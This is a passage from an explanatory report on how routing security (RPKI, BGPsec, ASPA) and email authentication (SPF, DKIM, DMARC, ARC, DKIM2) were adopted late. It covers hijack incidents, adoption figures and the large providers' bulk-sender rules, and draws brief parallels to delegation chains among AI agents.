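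The attacker can then discard the traffic, impersonate the bank, or read the traffic and pass it on. If he had announced the same /24 as the bank, routers would have chosen between the two routes by cost and path length, and he would have received only some of the traffic. (Most networks ignore IPv4 blocks smaller than a /24, so real attackers usually announce a /24 inside a larger block.)

The best-known early case was an accident on 25 April 1997, when a router at a small American internet provider, AS 7007, received routes to much of the internet, broke them into /24 blocks and announced them as its own. Other networks chose these routes because they were more specific, and sent the provider far more traffic than it could carry.

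Pakistan Telecom caused a similar failure on 24 February 2008. It wanted to block YouTube inside Pakistan, so it announced a more specific route for YouTube's addresses. Its upstream provider accepted the route and passed it to the rest of the internet, so YouTube's traffic from around the world went to Pakistan for roughly two hours, as IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) recounts.

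Neither company meant to disrupt the wider internet. A check that catches honest mistakes like these may not stop an attacker, who can study it and work around it.

### Signing the whole path

*Secure Border Gateway Protocol* (Kent, Lynn and Seo, 2000) proposed S-BGP, a system meant to stop attackers too. The holder of an address block would sign a statement naming the network that could originate it. Each network on the path would then sign the route, together with the next network's number, before passing it on. In the example, the bank would sign a permission for AS 64497 to pass on its route, and AS 64497 would sign one for AS 64500. The attacker could not put AS 64510 into the path because he would have no signature that named it.

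S-BGP would have required the registries that hand out addresses to issue certificates for them. Routers would have had to store and check several signatures for each route, when they had little memory or computing power to spare. A network that adopted S-BGP would have gained little until the other networks on its paths did the same.

Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues write in *Beyond Origin Validation* (2026) that S-BGP and two similar proposals offered stronger guarantees than anything in use today but "went nowhere". They add that the computation required was the main obstacle in 2011 but no longer is, because modern routers can handle the cryptography. Path signatures still haven't spread, so computation was probably not the only obstacle.

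In 2017, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, published BGPsec (RFC 8205), a standard based on S-BGP's path signatures. Working software exists, but almost no networks use it. A network without BGPsec cannot pass the signatures on, so one such network on a path removes the protection.

Suppose that a route involves four networks and that each has adopted BGPsec with probability f, independently of the others. The signatures reach the end only if all four have adopted, which has probability

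f⁴

If half of all networks adopt, about 6 percent of such routes have complete signatures, rising to 41 percent at 80 percent adoption and 66 percent at 90 percent. (Real adoption would not be random, and the results would be better if the large networks that sit on many paths adopted first.) The first adopters therefore gain almost nothing, which is the worst case for the adoption threshold described earlier.

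Even a fully signed route may not help, because a router that puts cost and path length ahead of security will abandon it for a false, unsigned route that looks cheaper or shorter. For *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013) surveyed 100 network operators on how they would rank security against other reasons for choosing a route, then modelled attacks under the policies the operators favoured. Under those policies, partly deployed path signatures added little protection to what checking the origin already gave. The signatures worked much better if networks put signed routes first, but a network that does so may have to pay more to deliver its traffic.

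### Checking only the origin

Checking a route's origin requires only the address holder and a receiving network to take part, not the networks between them. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) provides the signed records for this check. It keeps the part of S-BGP that covered who may originate routes for which addresses, but leaves the path unsigned. Kent co-wrote the document that set out RPKI's architecture.

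The IETF started work on RPKI in 2006, and the regional registries began issuing certificates in 2011. In 2013, only about a dozen internet providers worldwide had deployed it, mostly in tests (Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner, *RPKI*, 2024).

A registry certifies that the bank holds 203.0.113.0/24. The bank then signs a route origin authorization (ROA), which lists the block, the network that may originate it and the smallest piece that this network may announce separately. Other networks run a program that downloads all such records, checks the signatures and gives their routers a plain list. The routers only compare each announcement with the list, so they do no cryptography for this, and BGP's messages do not change.

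The outcome of each comparison is valid, invalid or not found. The table gives the results if the bank's ROA names AS 64496 and allows nothing smaller than a /24.

| Block announced | Path | Outcome | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.0/24 | 64497 64496 | Valid | The bank's real route |
| 203.0.113.0/24 | 64510 | Invalid | Wrong origin |
| 203.0.113.0/25 | 64510 64496 | Invalid | Block smaller than the ROA allows |
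| 203.0.113.0/24 | 64510 64496 | Valid | False route with the bank's number copied in |
| 198.51.100.0/24 | 64510 | Not found | No ROA covers this block |

Networks that use the check reject invalid routes but accept those marked "not found", because rejecting the latter would cut off everyone who hasn't published a ROA. A published ROA shows every network that the bank has adopted the system, so an attacker gains nothing by leaving a signature off. This largely avoids the problem with unsigned payment requests, where the bank couldn't tell a forged request from one sent by an honest customer without a key. The bank is protected wherever networks check routes, even if most other address holders haven't published ROAs.

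### The false route that passes

The false /24 in the table passes because the check tests only the last number on the path. The attacker can write any number there, so he writes the bank's and poses as its neighbour. His route covers the same block as the real one, so he attracts traffic only from networks that prefer his path. If the bank's ROA had allowed blocks as small as a /25, his false /25 would also have been valid, and every network that accepted it would have sent him the traffic for those addresses.

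In 2026, an attacker used such a loose ROA against Softaculous, which makes the virtual server manager Virtualizor. Softaculous' update server had an address in a block of 65,536 belonging to Hetzner, a German hosting company, whose ROA allowed announcements for pieces as small as 256 addresses. At 20:57 UTC on 28 August, a false route appeared for the 256 addresses around the update server, with Hetzner's number as its origin. Madory's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (2026) explains that networks checking RPKI had no reason to drop it. Softaculous' *Security Incident* (2026) reports that, at the peaks, about 72 percent of the 368 networks feeding a public monitoring service were sending this traffic towards the attacker.

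The false route also helped the attacker get a valid certificate for Softaculous's domains from Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates. Let's Encrypt verifies that an applicant controls a site by connecting to it from several places around the world. This is meant to catch local diversions, but this one was widespread enough to pass the check. The attacker then served a malicious update to a handful of servers over encrypted connections that gave no warning. Hetzner first stopped the diversion after nearly 12 hours by announcing the same small block of addresses itself. When it withdrew that route, the attacker resumed the diversion for another ten hours.

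Madory thinks a strict ROA would have limited the false route's spread enough for Let's Encrypt to notice the disagreement and refuse the certificate. Hetzner could have published one at any time, so careless use of RPKI contributed as much to this attack as the lack of path protection did.

A campaign against Chinese carriers is clearer evidence of the gap in RPKI's design. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructs it from public routing records. From 10 June to 7 July, two networks falsely claimed to be the origin of 13 small address blocks, none of which had a ROA. From 19 July, the forged routes kept the real origins but inserted a false network into the path above them. One snapshot from 1 August contained 1,294 China Mobile blocks with forged paths. BGPKIT at first checked only origins and wrongly concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July.

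The method changed while China's carriers were getting ROAs in bulk. The timing alone doesn't show that the ROAs caused the change, but Servillo and colleagues expect this kind of shift as origin checks spread, because attackers then gain less from false origins and relatively more from whatever nobody checks.

Some attackers bypass the cryptography. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes one who used forged identity documents to pose as the holder of an AS number. A multinational provider connected him without properly checking his identity.

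A newer kind of RPKI record, the Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), lets networks detect many false paths. A network uses it to list its providers, the networks it pays to connect it to the rest of the internet. The bank would list only AS 64497. Suppose the attacker's network is a customer of Ana's company and sends it the false path "64510 64496". When a customer sends its provider a route, every earlier step should also have been from customer to provider. AS 64510 isn't on the bank's list, so Ana's company can reject the route.

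The attacker could instead claim the path "64510 64497 64496", as if the bank's real provider had passed him the route. Ana's company can catch this only if AS 64497 has also published a list. If it hasn't, the false path is still longer, so networks will choose the real one more often.

ASPA is weaker than BGPsec because it establishes only that a path is plausible, not that the route travelled it. But networks publish and check ASPA records outside BGP, as they do with ROAs, so a network that ignores the records can't strip them out. ASPA also catches route leaks, in which a network passes on a genuine route to a neighbour that shouldn't receive it from that network. An origin check misses these leaks because the origin is correct. Servillo and colleagues cite an analysis in which deploying ASPA at well-placed networks cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96 percent.

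### How far adoption has got

Publishing a ROA, rejecting invalid routes and publishing an ASPA record are separate decisions, and networks have made much more progress on publishing ROAs than on the other two.

About a quarter of internet routes had ROAs in November 2020, according to Cloudflare (2020). *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reported that the share of IPv4 routes with ROAs passed half on 1 May 2024. Large networks had adopted ROAs first, so about 70 percent of the traffic Madory and Snijders measured was already going to blocks with valid routes. By 26 July 2026, ROAs covered 65.6 percent of IPv4 blocks, according to figures in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). IPinfo found that 70.3 percent of routed IPv4 and IPv6 blocks combined were valid that September.

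IPinfo attributes almost 60 percent of the past year's worldwide gain in ROA coverage, counted by addresses, to China. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes how the country's national registry, acting for a few very large carriers, began publishing ROAs in April 2026 and raised coverage of China's routes from 4 to 81 percent by July. One record grew to 19,975 entries. The increase took under four months, while similar progress took other countries many years. Outside China, coverage of IPv4 addresses rose from 58.0 to 63.2 percent, in line with the slow growth of earlier years.

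Far fewer networks reject invalid routes. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) put the share at 26.6 percent of its measurement points in February 2026. Servillo and colleagues cite a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2 percent did no origin checks and 12.3 percent had full protection. APNIC's explanation is that publishing a ROA carries little risk, while an operator that rejects routes may cut off its own customers because of someone else's mistake.

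The protection is stronger than these low figures suggest, because a few large networks carry traffic for many smaller ones. By May 2024, only one of the largest transit providers, those that pay nobody else to reach the rest of the internet, was still accepting invalid routes. IPinfo found that a typical valid route reached 596 of the routers that feed public monitoring services, while a typical invalid one reached two. The gap may partly reflect local mistakes that would never have spread far. In a more controlled test, RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, deliberately announces some invalid routes alongside valid ones. Madory and Snijders found that the invalid routes reached far fewer networks.

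Networks have only just started to adopt ASPA. Over 2025 the number with an ASPA record rose from 87 to 556, or about 0.5 percent of all networks, according to APNIC (2026). By 26 July 2026 it had reached 2,229 of 87,892, or 2.5 percent, according to Ipregistry. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for checking the records. The IETF working group had reached consensus on it, but it was still a draft in August 2026.

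Now that more networks enforce origin checks, an incorrect ROA can also cause an outage. In January 2024, an intruder used the password "ripeadmin" to get into Orange España's registry account and altered its ROAs, so other networks treated many of the company's real routes as invalid. At least one route's reach fell below 20 percent. Kentik reports that a mistake in a ROA took all of North Korea's small internet offline.

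Legal and technical details have also hindered RPKI. Some providers refuse to sign the lengthy agreement that ARIN, the North American registry, requires from anyone using its records, so ROAs published through ARIN protect slightly less. Schulmann and colleagues found that one of the four main checking programs rejected Amazon's records because of an optional name field that the standards didn't mention. Networks using that program therefore left more than 6,000 of Amazon's address blocks unprotected.

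### The US government's attempt to speed it up

In a September 2024 roadmap, the White House called RPKI mature and ready to use and urged all US networks to adopt it. It blamed slow adoption on decision makers who didn't understand the risk, operators who gave it low priority, and administrative trouble with the registries.

Schulmann and colleagues disputed the word "mature". They found vulnerable software and conflicting requirements spread over about 40 standards documents. Most deployments also failed open, so routers went back to accepting everything if the checking program stopped working. This is safer for day-to-day service, but it gives an attacker a reason to crash the program. They still subtitled their paper "Not Perfect But Good Enough", and invalid routes later spread less, which supports that view.

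The roadmap could recommend measures but not require them. In June, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, had proposed requiring every broadband provider to write a confidential plan for securing BGP, and the largest providers to also file public data each quarter (FCC, 2024). The rule would have required providers to report on their progress, but not to reject invalid routes.

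The proposal also had a weak legal basis. *FCC Proposes Secure Routing Plans for Providers* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the FCC relied mainly on its recent decision to classify broadband as a telecommunications service. A federal appeals court struck down that decision in January 2025. Under new leadership, the FCC also turned against this kind of regulation. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), it withdrew a separate set of proposed security rules in favor of voluntary cooperation with carriers.

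The FCC has not formally dropped the BGP proposal. Its *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (August 2026) still lists the proposal among long-term actions, with the last step dated September 2024 and the next "undetermined". The share of blocks with ROAs kept rising without the rule, though the rule might have sped up the rejection of invalid routes in the United States.

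### A smaller goal, reached slowly

In June 2026 an attempt to block Telegram in India leaked out of the country, much as Pakistan's block on YouTube had in 2008. Madory counts the 2026 leak among the cases where RPKI's origin checks helped. RPKI has been a success against accidents of this kind, but a slow one. It took 18 years from the start of work at the IETF for ROAs to cover most IPv4 routes.

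RPKI is best described as a success at a smaller goal than the original one. Against deliberate attackers, "slow success" is too generous, because it implies that the original goal is only a matter of time. Kent, Lynn and Seo wanted to stop networks from announcing false paths. Twenty-six years later, BGPsec, the standard that would do this, has almost no users and no obvious way to gain them. ASPA will make many false paths detectable if enough networks publish and check the records, but it doesn't authenticate the path.

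Servillo and colleagues conclude that in routing "good enough and deployable" always beats a stronger design. That is sound advice for repairing BGP today, but it doesn't settle what BGP's designers should have done in 1989. They could not have required S-BGP, because routers of the time would have struggled to run it. A simple register of which network may originate which address block would have been much more practical, since routers need only the finished list and there were few networks to persuade.

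The difference between origins and paths matters for AI agents too. If Ana's agent passes her payment request to a second agent, which sends it to the bank, the bank needs evidence of every step. If an intermediary drops that evidence, the bank can't verify the chain, just as a network can't verify a BGPsec route that arrives without its signatures. A register of which agents belong to whom can be useful to the parties that check it even while it is small. Signed chains of delegation depend on everyone in the chain, so there is a stronger case for building them into the protocol from the start.

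## Email: from SPF to the bulk-sender rules

Email has much the same weakness as internet routing. Anyone who runs a mail server can send a message that appears to come from someone else's address. Engineers have published three sender authentication standards to prevent this: SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Adoption of DMARC was slow until October 2023, when Google and Yahoo announced that they would penalise bulk senders who didn't use it.

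### Why SMTP accepts any From address

Mail servers deliver messages using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, which dates from 1982. The sending server connects to the recipient's server and gives a return address, the recipient's address, and then the message. The two addresses work like those on an envelope. The "From" line that the recipient sees is part of the message, and SMTP treats it as text to deliver.

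SMTP doesn't require the return address and the From line to match, and there are good reasons to let them differ. A company may hire another firm to send its newsletter and want reports of failed deliveries to go to that firm. A mailing list passes on messages its members wrote, but its operator needs to know which addresses no longer work. Early servers also relayed mail for one another, so the machine that delivered a message often had no connection to its author.

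Suppose Ana's bank uses the domain bank.example and sends its mail from a server at 203.0.113.25. An attacker at 198.51.100.7 wants Ana to believe that the bank has locked her account. He connects to her email provider's server, gives security@bank.example as the return address, writes the same address in the From line and sends his message. Under the 1982 rules, her provider has no reason to refuse it.

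### One forged message and three checks

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether a server is allowed to send mail for a domain. The bank publishes a list of its mail servers in the Domain Name System. Ana's provider takes the domain from the return address, looks up the list and finds that 198.51.100.7 isn't on it, so the message fails the check.

However, SPF checks the return address, which Ana doesn't normally see. The attacker can register offers.example, publish an SPF list containing his own server and use that domain in the return address. His message passes SPF, and the From line still names the bank.

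With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the bank's server digitally signs the text of each message and some of its header lines, including From, then adds the signature and the signing domain's name to the header. Ana's provider fetches the bank's public key from the Domain Name System and checks the signature. The attacker can't sign as bank.example without the bank's secret key, but he can sign as offers.example, because DKIM doesn't require the signing domain to match the From line. He can also leave the signature off, as the thief could with Ana's payment request.

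DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties both checks to the address Ana sees. Her provider looks for a DMARC record for the domain in the From line, bank.example. If it finds one, it checks whether the message passed at least one of SPF and DKIM for a matching domain. Under the usual "relaxed" setting, news.bank.example matches bank.example, while the "strict" setting requires the two to be identical. The attacker's message passed both checks, but for offers.example, so it fails DMARC.

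In its record, the bank also asks receivers to do one of three things with messages that fail: take no action ("none"), treat them as suspicious, which usually means sending them to the spam folder ("quarantine"), or refuse them ("reject"). Publishing the record also closes the missing-signature loophole, much as publishing a ROA does for an address block.

The table shows how different messages fare if the bank has set everything up correctly.

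| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real message from the bank | Pass for bank.example | Pass for bank.example | Pass |
| Forgery with the bank's return address | Fail | No signature | Fail |
| Forgery with the attacker's return address and signature | Pass for offers.example | Pass for offers.example | Fail |
| Real message, forwarded unchanged | Fail | Pass for bank.example | Pass |
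| Real message, sent on by a mailing list that adds a footer | Pass for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |
| Fraud from the attacker's own domain, bank-alerts.example | Pass for bank-alerts.example | Pass for bank-alerts.example | Pass |

SPF first appeared in 2006 as an experimental specification, 24 years after SMTP, and its current version dates from 2014. The IETF published DKIM in 2007 and revised it in 2011. DMARC came from an industry consortium. According to Verkh's *RFC 9989*, DMARC appeared in the IETF's document series in March 2015 as an informational document rather than a standard.

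A revised DMARC replaced that version on 20 May 2026 and moved the protocol onto the IETF's standards track, as *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports. The basic test is the same, but domain owners can now set a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist, which attackers might otherwise invent. They can no longer ask receivers to apply a policy to only a percentage of failing messages. Software now works out which domains belong to the same organisation by looking for records at each level of a name, instead of consulting a separate list of endings such as .co.uk.

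### What broke

Sender authentication works best when mail travels straight from the author's organisation to the recipient's provider, but a lot of mail doesn't. Suppose Ana has given her bank an old university address that forwards everything to her current mailbox. Her provider receives the bank's message from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's list, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature survives if the university changes nothing, and that alone is enough for the message to pass DMARC. For this reason, the revised standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), forbids domain owners who ask providers to reject failing mail from relying on SPF alone.

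Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often add a tag to the subject line or a footer to the text, and either change can break the DKIM signature. Suppose Ana's employer asks receivers to reject messages that fail authentication, and she posts to a mailing list from her work address. The other subscribers' providers refuse her message. The list's software may then treat those subscribers' addresses as invalid and remove them from the list.

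This became a widespread problem about a decade ago, when large consumer mail systems started asking receivers to reject messages that failed DMARC. To get their mail delivered, list operators replaced the author's real address in the From line, which DMARC was supposed to make trustworthy. A message from bob@example.com might now appear to come from the list itself, or from bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. Herr and Levine call such workarounds "far from ideal" but say that operators now treat them as a fact of life.

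The revised standard includes rules to limit the damage. Domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish a "reject" policy. Receivers must not refuse a message only because the domain's policy is "reject". Without other evidence, they must treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine". Operators of existing mail systems can ignore this advice as easily as they can ignore a new feature, and Herr and Levine don't expect much from it. They write that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that it is "unlikely that any advice in this document will change that".

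### ARC and DKIM2

ARC (Authenticated Received Chain), an experimental protocol from July 2019, was an attempt to repair forwarding. When Ana's message reaches the mailing list, the list's server confirms that her employer's signature is valid. It records this result in the header and signs the record, then adds the footer and sends the message on. The employer's signature no longer matches the text when the next provider checks it, but that provider can read the list's signed statement that the signature was valid on arrival. If the message passes through several servers, each can add its own statement, forming a chain.

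An attacker can also run a server that signs false statements of this kind. The receiving provider can verify who made a statement but not whether it is true, so it has to decide which forwarders to believe. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) summarises the lesson as "Signatures Are Not Trust" and reports that nobody built a reputation system for the internet's forwarders in ten years of trying. Providers that used ARC kept lists of intermediaries they already trusted, which didn't help them judge any others. ARC also didn't record what an intermediary had changed. It was most useful inside single organisations, where the operator already controlled every server.

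Adams and Levine want the IETF to declare the experiment over and tell people to stop deploying ARC. The working group's charter, reproduced in Potaroo's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc) Internet Drafts*, set November 2026 as the target for requesting that change. Yet in 2024 Google was asking anyone who regularly forwarded mail to add ARC headers, according to dmarcian's *Understanding Gmail and Yahoo DMARC Requirements*. Microsoft recommended ARC too in 2025, according to a copy of its announcement, *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders*.

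ARC's failure is a warning for anyone designing signed chains of delegation. If Ana's payment request passes through two agents, the bank can verify both signatures and still not know whether the first agent reported her wishes correctly. The bank needs either a reason to trust that agent or an approval that Ana signed herself.

The proposed successor to DKIM uses some of ARC's ideas. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) has each server that forwards a message add a signature, as ARC did. A server that changes the message must also include a "recipe" for undoing the change. If a mailing list adds a footer, the receiver can use the recipe to remove it and check the author's signature against the original text. The receiver no longer has to trust the list about who wrote the original, though it still has to judge whether the added text is harmless.

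DKIM2 also deals with replay attacks, in which an attacker gets a reputable service to sign one malicious message, then sends copies to a huge number of people. The signature stays valid because ordinary DKIM doesn't cover the delivery address on the envelope. DKIM2 signatures do, so a receiver can tell that a copy was meant for someone else.

The DKIM2 specification was still a working-group draft on 1 November 2026, and PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* says that no mailbox provider had deployed it as of August. The specification's three authors work for Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, so at least some large providers are interested. But forwarders will have to install new software to sign messages and write recipes, and many never installed ARC.

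### The rules for bulk senders

In 2017, two years after the first DMARC specification, only about 5 percent of the million most popular domains had a DMARC record, according to *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018). A domain owner could adopt DMARC without waiting for anyone else, but gained little unless receivers checked mail against the record. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) argued that DMARC needed outside incentives to reach a critical mass. It suggested, among other things, that governments or major email providers force sensitive domains, such as those of banks, to publish records.

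Google started with a mild version of this in 2022, when it began requiring some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail addresses. On 3 October 2023, it announced stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024 (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*), and Yahoo announced similar ones. Microsoft followed in 2025. Few businesses can risk having these companies refuse their mail, so the rules had a force that the standards lacked.

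| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of enforcement | February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Who counts as a bulk sender | Domains sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | Domains sending a "significant volume" | Domains sending 5,000 or more messages a day to its consumer services |
| Authentication | SPF and DKIM, with at least one matching the From domain | SPF and DKIM, with at least one matching the From domain | SPF and DKIM, with at least one matching the From domain |
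| Minimum DMARC policy | None | None | None |
| Penalties | Delay, spam folder or rejection | Spam folder or rejection | Rejection |

Google and Yahoo also require marketing mail to have a one-click unsubscribe option, and expect senders to act on requests within two days. Google tells senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3 percent. Gmail requires only SPF or DKIM from senders below the bulk threshold.

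The threshold covers more senders than it might seem to. Google counts mail from subdomains towards the total, and a domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Yahoo refuses to publish a number, according to DMARCguard. dmarcian quotes Yahoo telling senders that forged messages count towards the mail it looks at for enforcement. A small company could therefore come under Yahoo's rules because criminals were using its name.

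Google phased in the penalties. In February 2024 it began returning temporary errors for a small share of the mail that broke the rules, so that senders would notice the problem and fix it. In April it started rejecting some of this mail, and it gradually raised the share. If three quarters of a company's messages complied, only the other quarter was at risk of rejection. In June Google began enforcing the requirements for a DMARC record and one-click unsubscribing.

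In November 2025 Google said it was "ramping up" enforcement, with temporary and permanent rejections for mail that didn't comply. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) points out that the requirements had not changed. Google's FAQ is unclear about the penalty for not having a DMARC record. According to its list of requirements, the sender only loses access to help with delivery problems, but according to its list of error codes, Gmail also slows down the sender's mail.

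Microsoft announced on 2 April 2025 that failing messages would at first go to the junk folder. By the end of the month it had decided to reject them from the start, according to Spam Resource's *Cinco de Microsoft is here* (2025). Microsoft said it wanted to avoid confusion about why a message was in the junk folder, in a statement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. Some confusion may remain, because Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the original plan.

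### What the rules achieved

Google reported that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages after the bulk-sender rules took effect, a drop of 265 billion messages in 2024. It also said that 50 percent more bulk senders had started following good security practice. Forbes published these figures, and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats them. If the 65 percent and 265 billion figures describe the same comparison, Gmail users still received about 143 billion unauthenticated messages.

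Google also reported a 75 percent fall, which is easy to confuse with this one. Kumaran gave that figure in the October 2023 announcement, before the bulk-sender rules took effect, and it describes the effect of the milder 2022 requirement. If Google measured both falls in the same way and the volume held steady between them, about 9 percent of the original unauthenticated mail was left by the end of 2024.

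Valimail, which sells DMARC services, counted 2.5 million domains that newly published authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. The timing strongly suggests that the rules were the reason. But counts of new records can overstate lasting adoption because some owners later remove their records.

None of these figures measures fraud. The number of unauthenticated messages falls when an honest shop starts signing its newsletter, which was already harmless, and also when a spammer registers a domain and signs his spam. Google's figures are good evidence that senders authenticate their mail when a large receiver requires it, but much weaker evidence that Gmail users lose less money to criminals.

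Some legitimate mail now goes missing. Hager and Petrlic (2026) studied messages that providers rejected even though the senders had done everything correctly. They traced the errors to failures in the Domain Name System, where receivers look up the records they need to check a message. Forwarding is another likely cause. A person commenting on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* had bought event tickets with an address that had forwarded mail for over 20 years. The two confirmations arrived, but the message needed to open the tickets did not. The buyer blamed Microsoft's new rules but had no way to confirm it.

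### Publishing a record or asking for rejection

All three companies accept a DMARC policy of "none", under which a domain's owner asks receivers to do nothing about forgeries. Valimail reports that most email marketers who rushed to comply published that policy. Most also failed to give an address for receivers' reports, so they wouldn't find out if someone forged their domain. A count of domains with DMARC records therefore greatly overstates how many have asked for protection.

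A policy of "none" is meant to be a first step. The domain owner reads the reports for a while to find services, such as a payroll company or ticket system, that send mail in its name without proper authentication, then fixes the authentication. Herr and Levine advise organisations whose staff send everyday mail to spend at least a month at "none" and as long at "quarantine" before they consider "reject". An owner that moves to a stricter policy without doing this work may get its own invoices blocked, whereas publishing "none" takes a few minutes and breaks nothing. The companies required only that easy step and left the harder move to a stricter policy voluntary.

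When asked why it didn't require more, Microsoft replied under its *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025) that it wanted to move towards stricter authentication "without causing major email disruptions". It left out business accounts because their complicated mail routes can break DMARC. Google's rules likewise cover only mail to personal accounts, and Google doesn't require forwarded or mailing-list messages to match the From domain. This caution is sensible given what happened to mailing lists.

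The weak minimum also matters less at the three companies than elsewhere, because they require a bulk sender's mail to match its From domain whatever policy the owner has published. Microsoft, for example, should reject a message that forges a high-volume domain even if that domain's policy is "none". A smaller provider that only follows the owner's policy would deliver it.

In 2017 the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to adopt SPF, DKIM and DMARC within a year and to move to a policy of "reject". According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), the share of agencies' domains using DMARC rose from about 14 percent to over 91 percent within 18 months, and later passed 99 percent. This is better evidence for mandates than for DMARC in general, because the government was ordering its own agencies and could wait for them to fix their mail. The same order to every company in the world would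 run into the mailing-list problem on a much larger scale.

Even a policy of "reject" depends on receivers to enforce it. *Forward Pass* (2023) found three mail providers and one mailing-list provider, Gaggle, that didn't enforce DMARC. Gaggle would accept a forged message that had failed the DMARC check and forward it with new headers, and the message would then pass. A receiver that enforced DMARC could therefore deliver the forgery because the forwarder hadn't.

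### Fraud that passes every check

DMARC covers only forgery of someone else's exact domain in the From line. Herr and Levine explicitly leave out domains that merely look similar. An attacker who can no longer forge bank.example can register bank-alerts.example, publish SPF, DKIM and DMARC records for it, and pass all three checks. Google's rules don't prevent this, and following them may help the attacker's mail get through.

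An attacker who switches from bank.example to a new domain loses the benefit of the bank's good reputation, because the new domain has none. Once people report his messages, providers can block that domain without any risk to the bank's mail. Much of the practical value of authentication is that it gives spam filters a reliable name to attach a reputation to. But new domains are cheap, and the attacker may need only a few hours.

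The display name is even easier to abuse. A From line can contain a name as well as an address, such as "Ana's Bank" followed by an address at offers.example. Many mail programs show the name more prominently than the address or hide the address. DMARC checks only the domain in the address, so an attacker can write any name and the message will pass as long as offers.example is properly set up.

Overly broad SPF records leave another gap, like the loose ROA in the Softaculous attack. Herr and Levine warn that many domain owners have listed very large ranges of internet addresses as permitted senders. If the bank's list covers a whole hosting company, an attacker who rents a server there may be able to send mail that passes SPF, and therefore DMARC, for bank.example.

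Finally, an attacker can steal the password of an employee of the bank and send messages from that person's account. The mail leaves from the bank's real server, with the bank's real signature and an accurate From line. All three checks pass, as they should, because they establish which domain sent a message, not which person.

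## Large companies as enforcers of late security, and the power this gives them

Google, Yahoo and Microsoft got bulk senders to authenticate their mail by threatening to refuse it. Browser makers have put similar pressure on websites, with more success. In 2015, between 30 and 45 percent of the pages people opened in Google's Chrome browser came over an encrypted connection. By about 2020 the share was 95 to 99 percent (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, *HTTPS by default*, 2025). This is strong evidence that security can be added late. But the companies that enforce web security now have great power over who can run a website or vouch for one.

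### Two decades of an unencrypted web

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, became a published standard in 1996 without encryption. Anyone on the path between a reader and a website, such as the owner of a café's wifi, could read or change the page. HTTPS sends the same traffic through an encrypted connection. The site first sends the browser a certificate for its domain name, and the browser checks that the certificate traces back to a certificate authority (CA) on its trusted list.

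HTTPS was a standard by 2000, but for years its main users were sites that took payments, because the card industry required it. Other site owners had little reason to adopt it, since certificates cost money, installing one was hard even for experts, and a site that stayed with HTTP faced no penalty. Bucknall and colleagues note that in 2017 half of the most popular sites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller ones didn't support HTTPS at all.

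Let's Encrypt made certificates free and let software on a website's server request and renew them without human help. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) set it up with money from Mozilla, Cisco and three other sponsors, and it issued its first certificate in September 2015. One sponsor, the established CA IdenTrust, also signed Let's Encrypt's own certificate, so browsers that trusted IdenTrust accepted certificates from Let's Encrypt. ISRG's *10 years* (2025) dates the millionth certificate to March 2016 and the 100 millionth to June 2017.

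The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credited a sizeable part of the growth in HTTPS use to hosting companies such as WordPress.com, Shopify and Squarespace (quoted in Price, 2016, *EFF*). These companies turned on HTTPS for all the sites they hosted, so many site owners never had to decide whether to use it. The US government had also told federal agencies to support HTTPS on all their websites by the end of 2016.

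Browsers also pressed sites to encrypt. Chrome began labelling HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" in 2017, and extended the label to all HTTP pages in 2018. By the end of 2017, 66 percent of page loads in Firefox were already encrypted (EFF, 2017). Free certificates and hosting companies therefore probably did more than the labels to start the growth in encryption, though Google had announced its plans in advance and some site owners may have acted early.

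Page loads overstate how many sites had adopted encryption midway through this transition, because a few popular sites account for so many of them. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) noted that most page views were encrypted although only a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS. Smaller sites have since caught up. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) puts the share of websites using encryption at 88 percent or more, up from less than 40 percent when Let's Encrypt was becoming popular.

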